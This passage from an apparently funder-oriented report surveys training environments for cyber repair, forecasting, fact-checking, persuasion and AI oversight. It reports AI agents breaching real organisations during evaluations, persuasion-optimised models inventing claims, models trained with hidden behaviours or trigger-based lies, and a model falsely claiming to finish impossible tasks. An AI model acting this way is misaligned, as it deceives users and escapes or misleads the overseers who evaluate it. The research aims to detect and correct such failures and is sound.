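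Other organisations have backed Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests and called the model a step up from earlier ones. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Only Anthropic knows what the model trained on. If the company continued to train models to find and repair flaws, as it had for Sonnet 4.5, that training may have contributed to the model's ability.

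If Carlini and colleagues are right about the cause, much of the attack skill will come from ordinary commercial training. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that companies have independent economic reasons to improve AI's coding. A modest repair environment might then give attackers little that they wouldn't soon have anyway. But general training would also improve the model's patches, so the environment might add little for defenders too.

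General coding practice doesn't always improve a model's security skills. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports that adding general coding problems to the training of a specialised flaw-finding model didn't help it reason better about flaws. The paper suggests this may be because the model had already seen plenty of similar code.

### The missing experiment

Existing studies of repair training measure only repair, not whether the system also becomes better at attack. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning could repair flaws in unfamiliar projects. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) describes an agent that kept lessons from one repair benchmark and used them on another, where it fixed 34 of 79 flaws, about three more than without the lessons.

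A funder could commission the missing test. Researchers would train three copies of an open model with the same amount of computing: one on repair, one on ordinary programming, and one on finding and triggering flaws. They would then test each copy on all the steps, including exploitation, in an isolated facility. The copy trained on ordinary programming is essential because companies will do that training anyway.

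Suppose the repair copy scored 6 points higher than the programming copy at patching and 2 points higher at exploiting. If models were generally improving by 2 points a month at patching and 4 at exploiting, repair training would have brought patching forward by three months and exploiting by half a month. The spillover, *s* in the earlier timing example, would be 0.5/3, or about 0.17. If exploiting were improving by only 1 point a month, the same scores would mean that training had brought exploiting forward by two months, and the spillover would be about 0.67. A funder deciding whether to pay for the environment would therefore need to know these rates of improvement as well as the test scores.

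### Teaching agents to hack, or avoiding it

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that avoiding offensive training is a mistake. If each attempt costs an attacker $2, an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts makes a profit whenever a success is worth more than $2,000. AI could therefore make it worthwhile to attack thousands of small organisations that once weren't worth a skilled hacker's time.

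Zhuo and colleagues also doubt that developers can keep attack skills away from criminals. Filtering training data doesn't remove a model's ability to reason about code. An attacker who has a copy of an open model can retrain it to stop refusing, and can use it where nobody is monitoring. So they want defenders to build strong attacking agents first and learn from them. They propose:

- benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack;
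- agents trained in simulated networks, where a computer can check whether an attack worked;
- strict controls, under which attacking agents stay in audited, isolated facilities and their findings help to train defensive agents for wider release.

They admit that training such agents is difficult because good data on real attacks are scarce. They argue that unreliability may not slow criminals' adoption of AI, since cheap automation has often spread before it worked well. They also think it unwise to plan on AI progress stalling.

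The plan's last step, in which an attacking agent trains a defensive one that is safe to release, is the least certain. Zhuo and colleagues would pass on patches, tests and explanations of flaws, but not the attacking agent's dangerous abilities. However, a test for a flaw often includes a way to trigger it, and the defensive agent must still understand how the flaw works. Somebody would have to measure the defensive agent's attack skill before releasing it, much as in the missing experiment.

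Isolation has also failed in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July. Anthropic disclosed that same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A funder of attack environments therefore has to budget for secure facilities, and developers may suddenly stop using the environments it has paid for.

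The opposite policy is to fund only tasks with low spillover. Anthropic followed a mild version with Sonnet 4.5, and CSET has called for research into whether defensive agents can be built without offensive ones. This policy spares a philanthropic funder from paying for attack skills that, according to Carlini and colleagues, are arriving without targeted training. But the steps that attack and defence share are often the easiest to check automatically. A computer can detect a crash in seconds, while reconstructing what an intruder did may take weeks. A funder who avoids shared steps will probably pay more for each task and get less reliable scores.

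### Testing both positions

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considers how better AI might affect each. Lohn calls these assessments preliminary and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. The list is still useful for checking both policies.

One familiar argument is that attackers need only one success. Lohn imagines a strong defensive agent that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and a weaker attacking agent that finds a thousand. If the defender missed even one of the thousand, the attacker may get in. Suppose the defender has a 99.9% chance of having fixed each weakness the attacker finds, independently of the others. The chance that it has fixed all thousand is then only about 37%. If the chance for each weakness is 99%, the chance of having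 fixed them all is less than one in 20,000.

This makes it hard for defenders to win by finding more flaws than the attacker, as Zhuo and colleagues hope they will. Defenders have better odds if a strong agent finds every flaw that a weaker one does, or if an attack needs several weaknesses in sequence. Defenders often have several layers of protection, and each gives them another chance to catch the intruder.

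Defenders also have to act on what they find. When Carlini and colleagues wrote about Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it found. Defenders can't keep taking systems offline, and many need approval for each change. Lohn expects faster technology to help attackers more than defenders where such approvals are the slowest step. Attackers would gain little from AI that helped administrators install patches safely, which strengthens the case for environments that train this skill.

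Several of the defensive advantages also support training tasks that give attackers little help. Defenders can record almost everything that happens on their own networks and run a large model on all of it. An intruder who ran the same model there, or sent out that much data, would risk discovery. Defenders can also choose how to set up their systems, and Lohn thinks expert-level AI could bring small organisations close to the standard of the best-protected companies. A funder could pay for tasks in which a model removes unnecessary access rights from a simulated company network without stopping anyone's work.

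Carlini and colleagues offer a historical reason to worry less about skills that attackers and defenders share. When researchers first used fuzzers on a large scale, people feared that the tools would help attackers, and they did. But fuzzers later became an important part of protecting open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, after a difficult transition in which attackers may have the advantage. Lohn, however, thinks attackers will probably benefit more if AI makes undiscovered flaws plentiful. AI that can design provably secure software might reverse this, which is another reason to fund proof tasks.

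Funders also have to consider which systems a task covers. Lohn points out that attackers often know little about specialised equipment such as industrial control systems, while its operators already understand it well. An environment that taught a model how a power station's controls work could therefore help attackers more than defenders, even if it contained no exploits. Training the model to recognise unusual commands in the station's logs would be more useful to defenders, although the model would have to learn some of the same facts.

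## Forecasting, fact-checking and calibrated belief

Forecasting is easier to check automatically than the rest of epistemics, because later events supply the answers. By late 2026 the best AI systems predicted about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. Fact-checking has no such neutral source of answers, so people have to label claims as true or false, and they often disagree. Training a model in either skill also teaches it to assemble evidence quickly, which is much of what makes AI persuasive, even when it is wrong.

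### A score that rewards honesty

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. The table shows the score they should expect if they report 70% and if they report other probabilities.

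| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Honesty gives the lowest expected penalty whatever the forecaster believes. If they believe the probability is q and say p, they should expect:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

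The forecaster's stated probability, p, does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so training would teach a model to exaggerate. A reward for picking the right side of 50% also fails, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalise overconfidence.

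A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, but calibration alone doesn't make them useful. The Brier score rewards both honest confidence and telling events apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Someone else says 80% on 30 of the days, 24 of which are wet, and 9% on the other 70, six of which are wet. They are also calibrated, but they score about 0.10.

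### Training on resolved questions

Turtel and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as a training reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Their 14-billion-parameter model read a question about an event, gave a probability and received the negative of its Brier score as the reward. If the model failed to give a usable number, one version of the reward applied the maximum penalty of 1. Another version applied a penalty of 0.25, the same as for answering 50%, to keep training from collapsing.

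*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it and a related study by the same group improved Brier scores by 5–10%. But with enough training, models can drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. Most likely, they start to memorise the outcomes of questions they see repeatedly. The Brier score punishes unjustified certainty, but certainty about a memorised outcome earns the best score. Stopping training early helps prevent this.

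Open-ended questions, such as who will win an election, need a different reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 50,000 questions made from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The model must give an answer and a confidence level. The standard Brier score for such questions adds up the squared errors over every possible answer. If the model puts confidence c on one answer and nothing on the rest, being right instead of wrong improves its score by 2c. At 2% confidence, that is only 0.04, so the score gives little reward for finding the best guess on a hard question.

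The developers therefore added a full point for a correct answer. This gives the model no incentive to overstate its confidence, because the point is the same whatever confidence it states. Training with the combined reward produced more accurate answers than training with the Brier score alone, while the Brier score was equally good, and the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. According to the survey, adding a Brier term to a correctness reward improved both accuracy and calibration, but researchers had not tested a model trained on such news questions against expert forecasters or with real money.

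A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, and the difference varies so much by chance that detecting it with reasonable confidence would take about 340 independent questions. Training averages over thousands of questions, but it still reinforces bad reasoning that happened to precede a good guess.

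*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses an alternative, rubrics that score how a model researched the question and can be applied before the outcome is known. A model could learn merely to look thorough, so a funder would probably want to keep real outcomes as the final test even if rubrics supplied most of the training signal.

### How well AI forecasts now

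ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and it generates the rest automatically from data such as share prices. The platform questions more often require judgement about unusual events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on platform questions.

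One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions they never saw. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions favour whoever has the most data, and that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but both points are sound. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

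Metaculus has a cleaner test, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026 it compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' combined forecast trailed the professionals' by 1.25 points per question, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 20.03 points a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 by the summer, again too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

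A bot also won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone, in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that its developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, so the comparison with professionals better shows where AI stands.

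Most of this progress doesn't seem to have required special training. The winner of the spring bot tournament, GreeneiBot2, searches the news with several commercial tools, runs general-purpose models and combines their answers. Metaculus's own bots, which use a simple prompt and a news search, failed to reach the top ten for the first time, so better tools around a model clearly help. Torchcast, which led ForecastBench's preliminary table, uses some models it trained itself, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they contribute. Hedge funds already pay for forecasts, so a grant for another environment of short-term questions would probably achieve little.

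### Leaked answers, slow answers and the wrong questions

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn against trusting claims that AI matches human forecasters. They find that test results are hard to trust because models can get answers from information published after the forecast date, and that even a sound result may not carry over to real forecasting.

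The simplest leak comes from training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank and predicts rising inflation. If its training text included news from 2022, it may be repeating what happened. Search tools can also leak answers when an old web page contains a later update. The choice of questions can reveal the answer too. If a dataset made in 2026 contains only resolved questions, "Will this minister resign before 2030?" can be in it only if the minister has already resigned or can no longer do so.

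Asking about events that haven't happened yet prevents all three. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment in which a model searches for evidence on such questions, gives probabilities, and receives a reward based on its Brier score once the outcomes are known. A model's forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of this training, when each day's version was tested on the same 500 questions.

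Forecasting questions that resolve within days can train a model this month, but a question about the next five years won't resolve until several generations of models later. A developer who wants faster feedback has to use past events and exclude anything written after them. Startups already do this with snapshots of old data. A public archive of exactly what was available on each date would give everyone else a useful ground-truth dataset, and it would be hard to reconstruct later. The archive would need to come with models trained only on text from before the dates in question, because later text in a model's training data could reveal the outcomes.

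Tournaments also favour questions that resolve soon and without argument, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A health ministry may care more about whether closing schools would slow an epidemic. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies four kinds of forecast at which AI has yet to prove itself:

- conditional forecasts, such as how likely a market crash is if a certain party wins;
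- causal forecasts, which ask whether the party's victory would itself bring on the crash;
- forecasts about AI, whose progress both people and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated;
- forecasts over many years.

We can't observe what would have happened if an election had gone the other way, so causal forecasts can't be checked against outcomes in the usual way. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to solve this with Freeciv, a free strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and replay it many times to see how often each result follows. They can then verify causal forecasts, at least inside the game. It is uncertain whether skill at forecasting Freeciv carries over to forecasting the effects of school closures, since training has rarely transferred to different kinds of task. Even so, this seems a better use of a funder's money than more forecasting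 questions about car deliveries.

### Who decides what is true

A fact-checking dataset needs somebody to label its claims. FEVER, a widely used dataset from 2018, contains about 185,000 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, often changing the meaning. Annotators then marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Relying on Wikipedia avoids most disputes, but a "supported" label means only that Wikipedia contains evidence for the claim. LIAR, from 2017, uses about 12,800 real statements that people had argued about and that editors at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale. The editors used their own judgement to choose between ratings such as "half true" and "mostly true", and to decide which politicians to check.

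Labellers will disagree about many such claims. If seven out of ten call a claim misleading, recording only the majority's view treats the claim as certainly misleading. Dropping the claim makes the dataset cleaner but removes the kind of case where readers most need help. Recording the 70% preserves the disagreement, so a model trained with a Brier score will learn to predict what share of labellers would object. Alternatively, the social network X shows a Community Note to everyone only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. That makes one-sided verdicts less likely, though people on both sides can share a mistake, and many notes on divisive subjects never appear.

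None of these methods stops a model from learning the labellers' opinions. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 claims and the labellers' shared political views lead them to mislabel 50. A model that had learned which claims are true would score 95%, while one that imitated the labellers would score 100%, so training favours the imitator. The mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, as with the verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because it only rewards the model for reporting its actual estimate of what the label will be.

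A funder could look for labels that reflect opinion by hiring two groups of labellers with opposing politics and training a copy of the same model on each group's labels. If the copies differ on a claim, its labels reflect opinion. It would also be worth testing the model on claims that were kept out of training and later settled by official records.

Narrower checks are safer because they don't require anyone's political judgement. A computer can often establish whether a cited article contains the quoted words, whether a figure matches the official table, or whether a photograph was online before the event it supposedly shows. These checks catch many false claims, though they don't settle whether the article is right. Forecasting can also help people judge sources. Preseen, a forecasting startup, is trying to score news pundits on how their past predictions turned out, though a pundit who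 predicts elections well may still be wrong about vaccines.

AI can do the labelling at a scale that people can't. For one of the persuasion studies described below, researchers used a model with web access to rate 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Such ratings are good enough to compare averages, but using them as a training reward would be riskier, since models learn to exploit such judges.

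### Arguments with no answer key

Judging the quality of an argument is harder still. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but most disputes are about the premises. In philosophy, experts who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it is wrong to create an unhappy person, and no later event will settle the question. Training a model on their votes would teach it which views are popular among philosophers.

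Some parts of the work can be checked. A model could earn a reward for finding a contradiction that the original author then accepts, or for describing an opponent's view so well that the opponent endorses the description. Such tasks are slow because they need particular people's time, and they reward useful habits more than correct conclusions. Studies of persuasion suggest that it would be a serious mistake to take the quicker route of asking ordinary readers which argument convinced them.

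### What training for persuasion does to accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss British political issues with 76,977 people for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each model tried to persuade the person of a set position, and people rated their agreement before and afterwards. The researchers also trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change somebody's mind most. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

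The table shows how persuasion and accuracy changed, in percentage points. Accuracy here means the share of claims that the fact-checking model rated as mostly accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
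| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a Llama model to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Models were less accurate where they were more persuasive, but lying doesn't seem to have persuaded people, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards seeing the false claims as a by-product of pushing a model to produce more facts. In the most persuasive conditions, the model made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with an average of fewer than 6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

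The method was also inexpensive. Choosing replies with the reward model raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching a much larger commercial model. Anyone training a model to persuade can test it by asking people for their views before and after they talk to it. Persuasion therefore already has a good verifier, whether or not funders pay for verifiers that check truth.

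Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI's persuasiveness with that of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, yet AI still changed people's views by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI didn't close the gap, but restricting the AI to human speed and message length did. This restriction also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

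People couldn't tell which persuaders to distrust, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). But AI's effect on attitudes mostly faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. The participants were also paid for conversations of around 14 minutes, longer than many voters would give a chatbot.

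Reinforcement learning may damage accuracy more than choosing among replies does. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small models rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, they went from about one made-up claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. They also made up more claims on subjects outside their training, such as nutrition.

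People might be easier to convince of true claims than false ones, which would limit the harm. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found some evidence of this in conversation, but in one of its experiments the effect held for human persuaders and not for language models. This may be because people, unlike models, find it awkward to argue for something they know is false.

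### Whether rewarding truth avoids the problem

Training a model on Brier scores rewards accurate forecasts, so it does not directly encourage the model to mislead anyone. But training in forecasting or fact-checking makes a model better at finding relevant evidence, and that skill could be used for persuasion. Someone could also reward a model for false claims that a fact-checking verifier accepts. This spillover is real but probably smaller than in cyber security, because training a model directly to persuade is already cheap.

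A developer whose model has to talk to people could penalize it for false claims. In the 2025 study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If a checker catches half of all false claims, the penalty has to exceed 0.6 points to outweigh the gain from inventing one. If the checker also wrongly flags a tenth of true claims, a penalty above 3 points would discourage those as well. That leaves a wide range of workable penalties, provided the checker's mistakes are random. But no penalty on individual claims will stop a model from choosing only the true facts that suit its case.

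Scoring the listener would deal with that. People could state how likely they think a claim is before and after a conversation, and the model's reward would be the improvement in their Brier score. Moving someone from 60% to 80% would earn the model 0.12 if the claim is true and lose it 0.28 if the claim is false. Half-truths would then be rewarded only if they left people better informed. The developer needs claims whose answers are known but which listeners can't look up, and enough paid listeners to keep the noise down. A model might also learn to inform people only on subjects where an answer key is likely to exist, and dishonest arguments on other subjects would be hard to notice.

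## Judging the work and conduct of other AI systems

AI oversight matters most for work that a developer's own staff can't check, but for that work the developer has no answer key to train or test an AI reviewer. Researchers therefore construct cases in which they know the answer and the reviewer doesn't, and hope that the skill carries over to cases where nobody knows the answer.

### Errors planted in good work

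Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had AI agents insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors were subtle, such as a flipped sign on a minor term, and others were blatant, such as a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. There were three faulty copies of each paper, with about four errors in each copy. The AI reviewers read these copies and an untouched one, which was used to measure how often they raised false alarms. A panel of three AI models decided which errors each review had caught.

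The table shows the share of errors that three models found in the astrophysics papers, first with a one-sentence request for a referee report and then with 978 lines of instructions.

| Model | One sentence | 978 lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

Detailed instructions helped the weaker reviewers a lot but barely helped the best one. The researchers' own system, which runs code and opens the cited papers, found 70.6% of the errors. On machine learning papers, it found 76.7% and GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 81.1%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Two models that other teams had trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. Training on human reviews may teach a model to sound like a reviewer more than to find mistakes, though these two models were also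 much smaller than the others.

Good planted errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that AI models caught the first set too easily. The researchers made harder cases by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. Some planted errors aren't really errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its own and judged 33 valid, two not really errors and five ambiguous.

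These datasets could serve as training environments if the verifier rewarded each planted error found and penalised false alarms on the clean copy. But a model might learn to recognise traces of editing instead of the errors. The planted errors also can't include mistakes that nobody has thought of, which may be the most dangerous ones in safety research.

### Models with a known hidden flaw

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model's behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Many models at first admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to.

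An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and named up to ten behaviours the model might be hiding, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, on which the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped less, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator also did slightly worse (30.9%) when it could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that holds open-ended conversations with a model. Petri's standard scenarios cover a fairly narrow range of situations.

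AuditBench is useful for comparing tools, but its scoring would make a poor training reward. An investigator that had learned the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten without asking a question and be right 71% of the time. Every model in the set also has a hidden behaviour, so the score doesn't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. A funder who wanted a training version would need many more behaviours, some models without hidden behaviours, and a penalty for false reports.

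### Datasets of lies

Another approach is to collect statements that a model made while believing them false and train a detector to tell them from honest ones. Liars' Bench, a dataset that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains lies and honest answers from four models in seven settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two of the settings. In one, the model has instructions either to be honest or to deceive, and a user asks it whether a statement is correct. In the other, researchers trained the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt began with a trigger, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, says Liars' Bench inspired the competition's leaderboard.

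In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that researchers can label such examples reliably. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to achieve a goal by making somebody believe something false. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned a reflex and isn't trying to mislead her. The trigger setting in Liars' Bench seems open to the same objection. A model told to play a dishonest press officer may only be acting a part. A prompt can also change what a model believes, and the model may then contradict its earlier answer sincerely.

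Liars' Bench avoids the question of motive by counting a statement as a lie whenever the model believes it to be false. Smith and colleagues think this may help but expect similar problems, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had difficulty labelling lies in a collection of about 200,000 examples. They asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief, then asked again under pressure and treated a contradictory answer as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed these cases with full information about each, about a quarter of the labels changed.

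Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half of the types of lie. On those types, the chance that the detector ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer rose from 60% to 95%. On the other types it was only 70–75%, barely better than asking the untrained model. Adding more varied training data didn't help. Training on one type of lie mainly helped with types that looked similar. For instance, training on a model denying that it could draw with text characters helped detect a model playing chess badly on purpose.

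*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively. For most families, it found little evidence that the models believed anything different from what they said. Llama 3.3 70B, on which AuditBench's main models are based, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar misconduct on 17–27% of yes-or-no questions before anyone had trained it to hide anything.

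They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning refers to the behaviour that their answers deny. Three of the four detectors they tested had a typical accuracy of 81–85% on models that had been told to lie. On the new models, their accuracy fell to 50–65%, where guessing would score 50%. The fourth detector reads the model's reasoning and scored 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the lies.

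Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can't prove a model is lying without showing what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. A dataset of proven lies will therefore leave out the lies that nobody can detect, and these may be the most important ones. Cooney and colleagues still think a moderately accurate detector could be useful alongside other auditing tools. Developing such a detector seems a reasonable purpose for a funded dataset, as long as nobody treats a high score on it as proof that a model is honest.

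False claims to have finished a task are easier to label. If a researcher sets an impossible programming task, any claim to have completed it must be false. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 made such claims 29% of the time. A developer would want to train out these claims even if the model made them by mistake.

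### Debates in which the judge can't see the answer

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. The experimenters withhold the right answer from the judge so they can measure whether the arguments helped. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier studies in which judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their errors in consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

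Some of these experiments used questions about a long text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debate may have helped there mainly by showing the judge useful quotations. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, which more closely resemble judging a research result that everyone can read but few can follow.

A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), kept the debater the same and varied the judge. It recorded each judge's initial belief to distinguish corrected mistakes from answers the judge already had right. Debate led non-experts, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgements. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for AI judges, in a setting where the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.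 It also cites work on four kinds of oversight contest, in which debate did best but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

If debate reliably helps only human judges, it will be an expensive verifier. At ten minutes per attempt, human judges would need almost 900,000 hours to score as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1's training used. Developers could more realistically use human-judged debates to test a cheaper verifier on a small sample.

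### Easier tasks in place of harder ones

A developer could also train a model on tasks that people can mark and hope that it improves at similar tasks that people can't mark. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the training may teach the wrong thing, and nobody can check this directly because people can't mark the harder task.

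Hopkins and colleagues failed to detect new types of lie, which is discouraging, although the new types weren't necessarily harder than the old ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two better tests. In the first, non-experts supervise a model on tasks that only experts can mark, and experts then check whether the supervision worked. In the second, a model receives the notes, code and early drafts of a research project that finished after its training data ends. The model continues the project, and researchers compare its work with what people eventually found. A funder could pay research groups to preserve and license such records, which would be very hard to reconstruct later.

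### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a large test of what AI can do for safety when the checks already exist. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct ten common failures of alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). The failures included deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests.

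Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. It wasn't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmark's data, and another AI model checked its code for violations.

Each method's score came from three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

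gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

They then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, even though its ordinary average would be 53%. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

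The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking), with 82% for deception. Three further tests checked whether the models had really changed:

- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures.
- The selected methods also worked on other models, 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- Under Petri, the trained models behaved better on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

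Gains from improving a model on a single benchmark did not generalise, so a funder should probably pay for several different benchmarks of the same failure and keep at least one of them secret.

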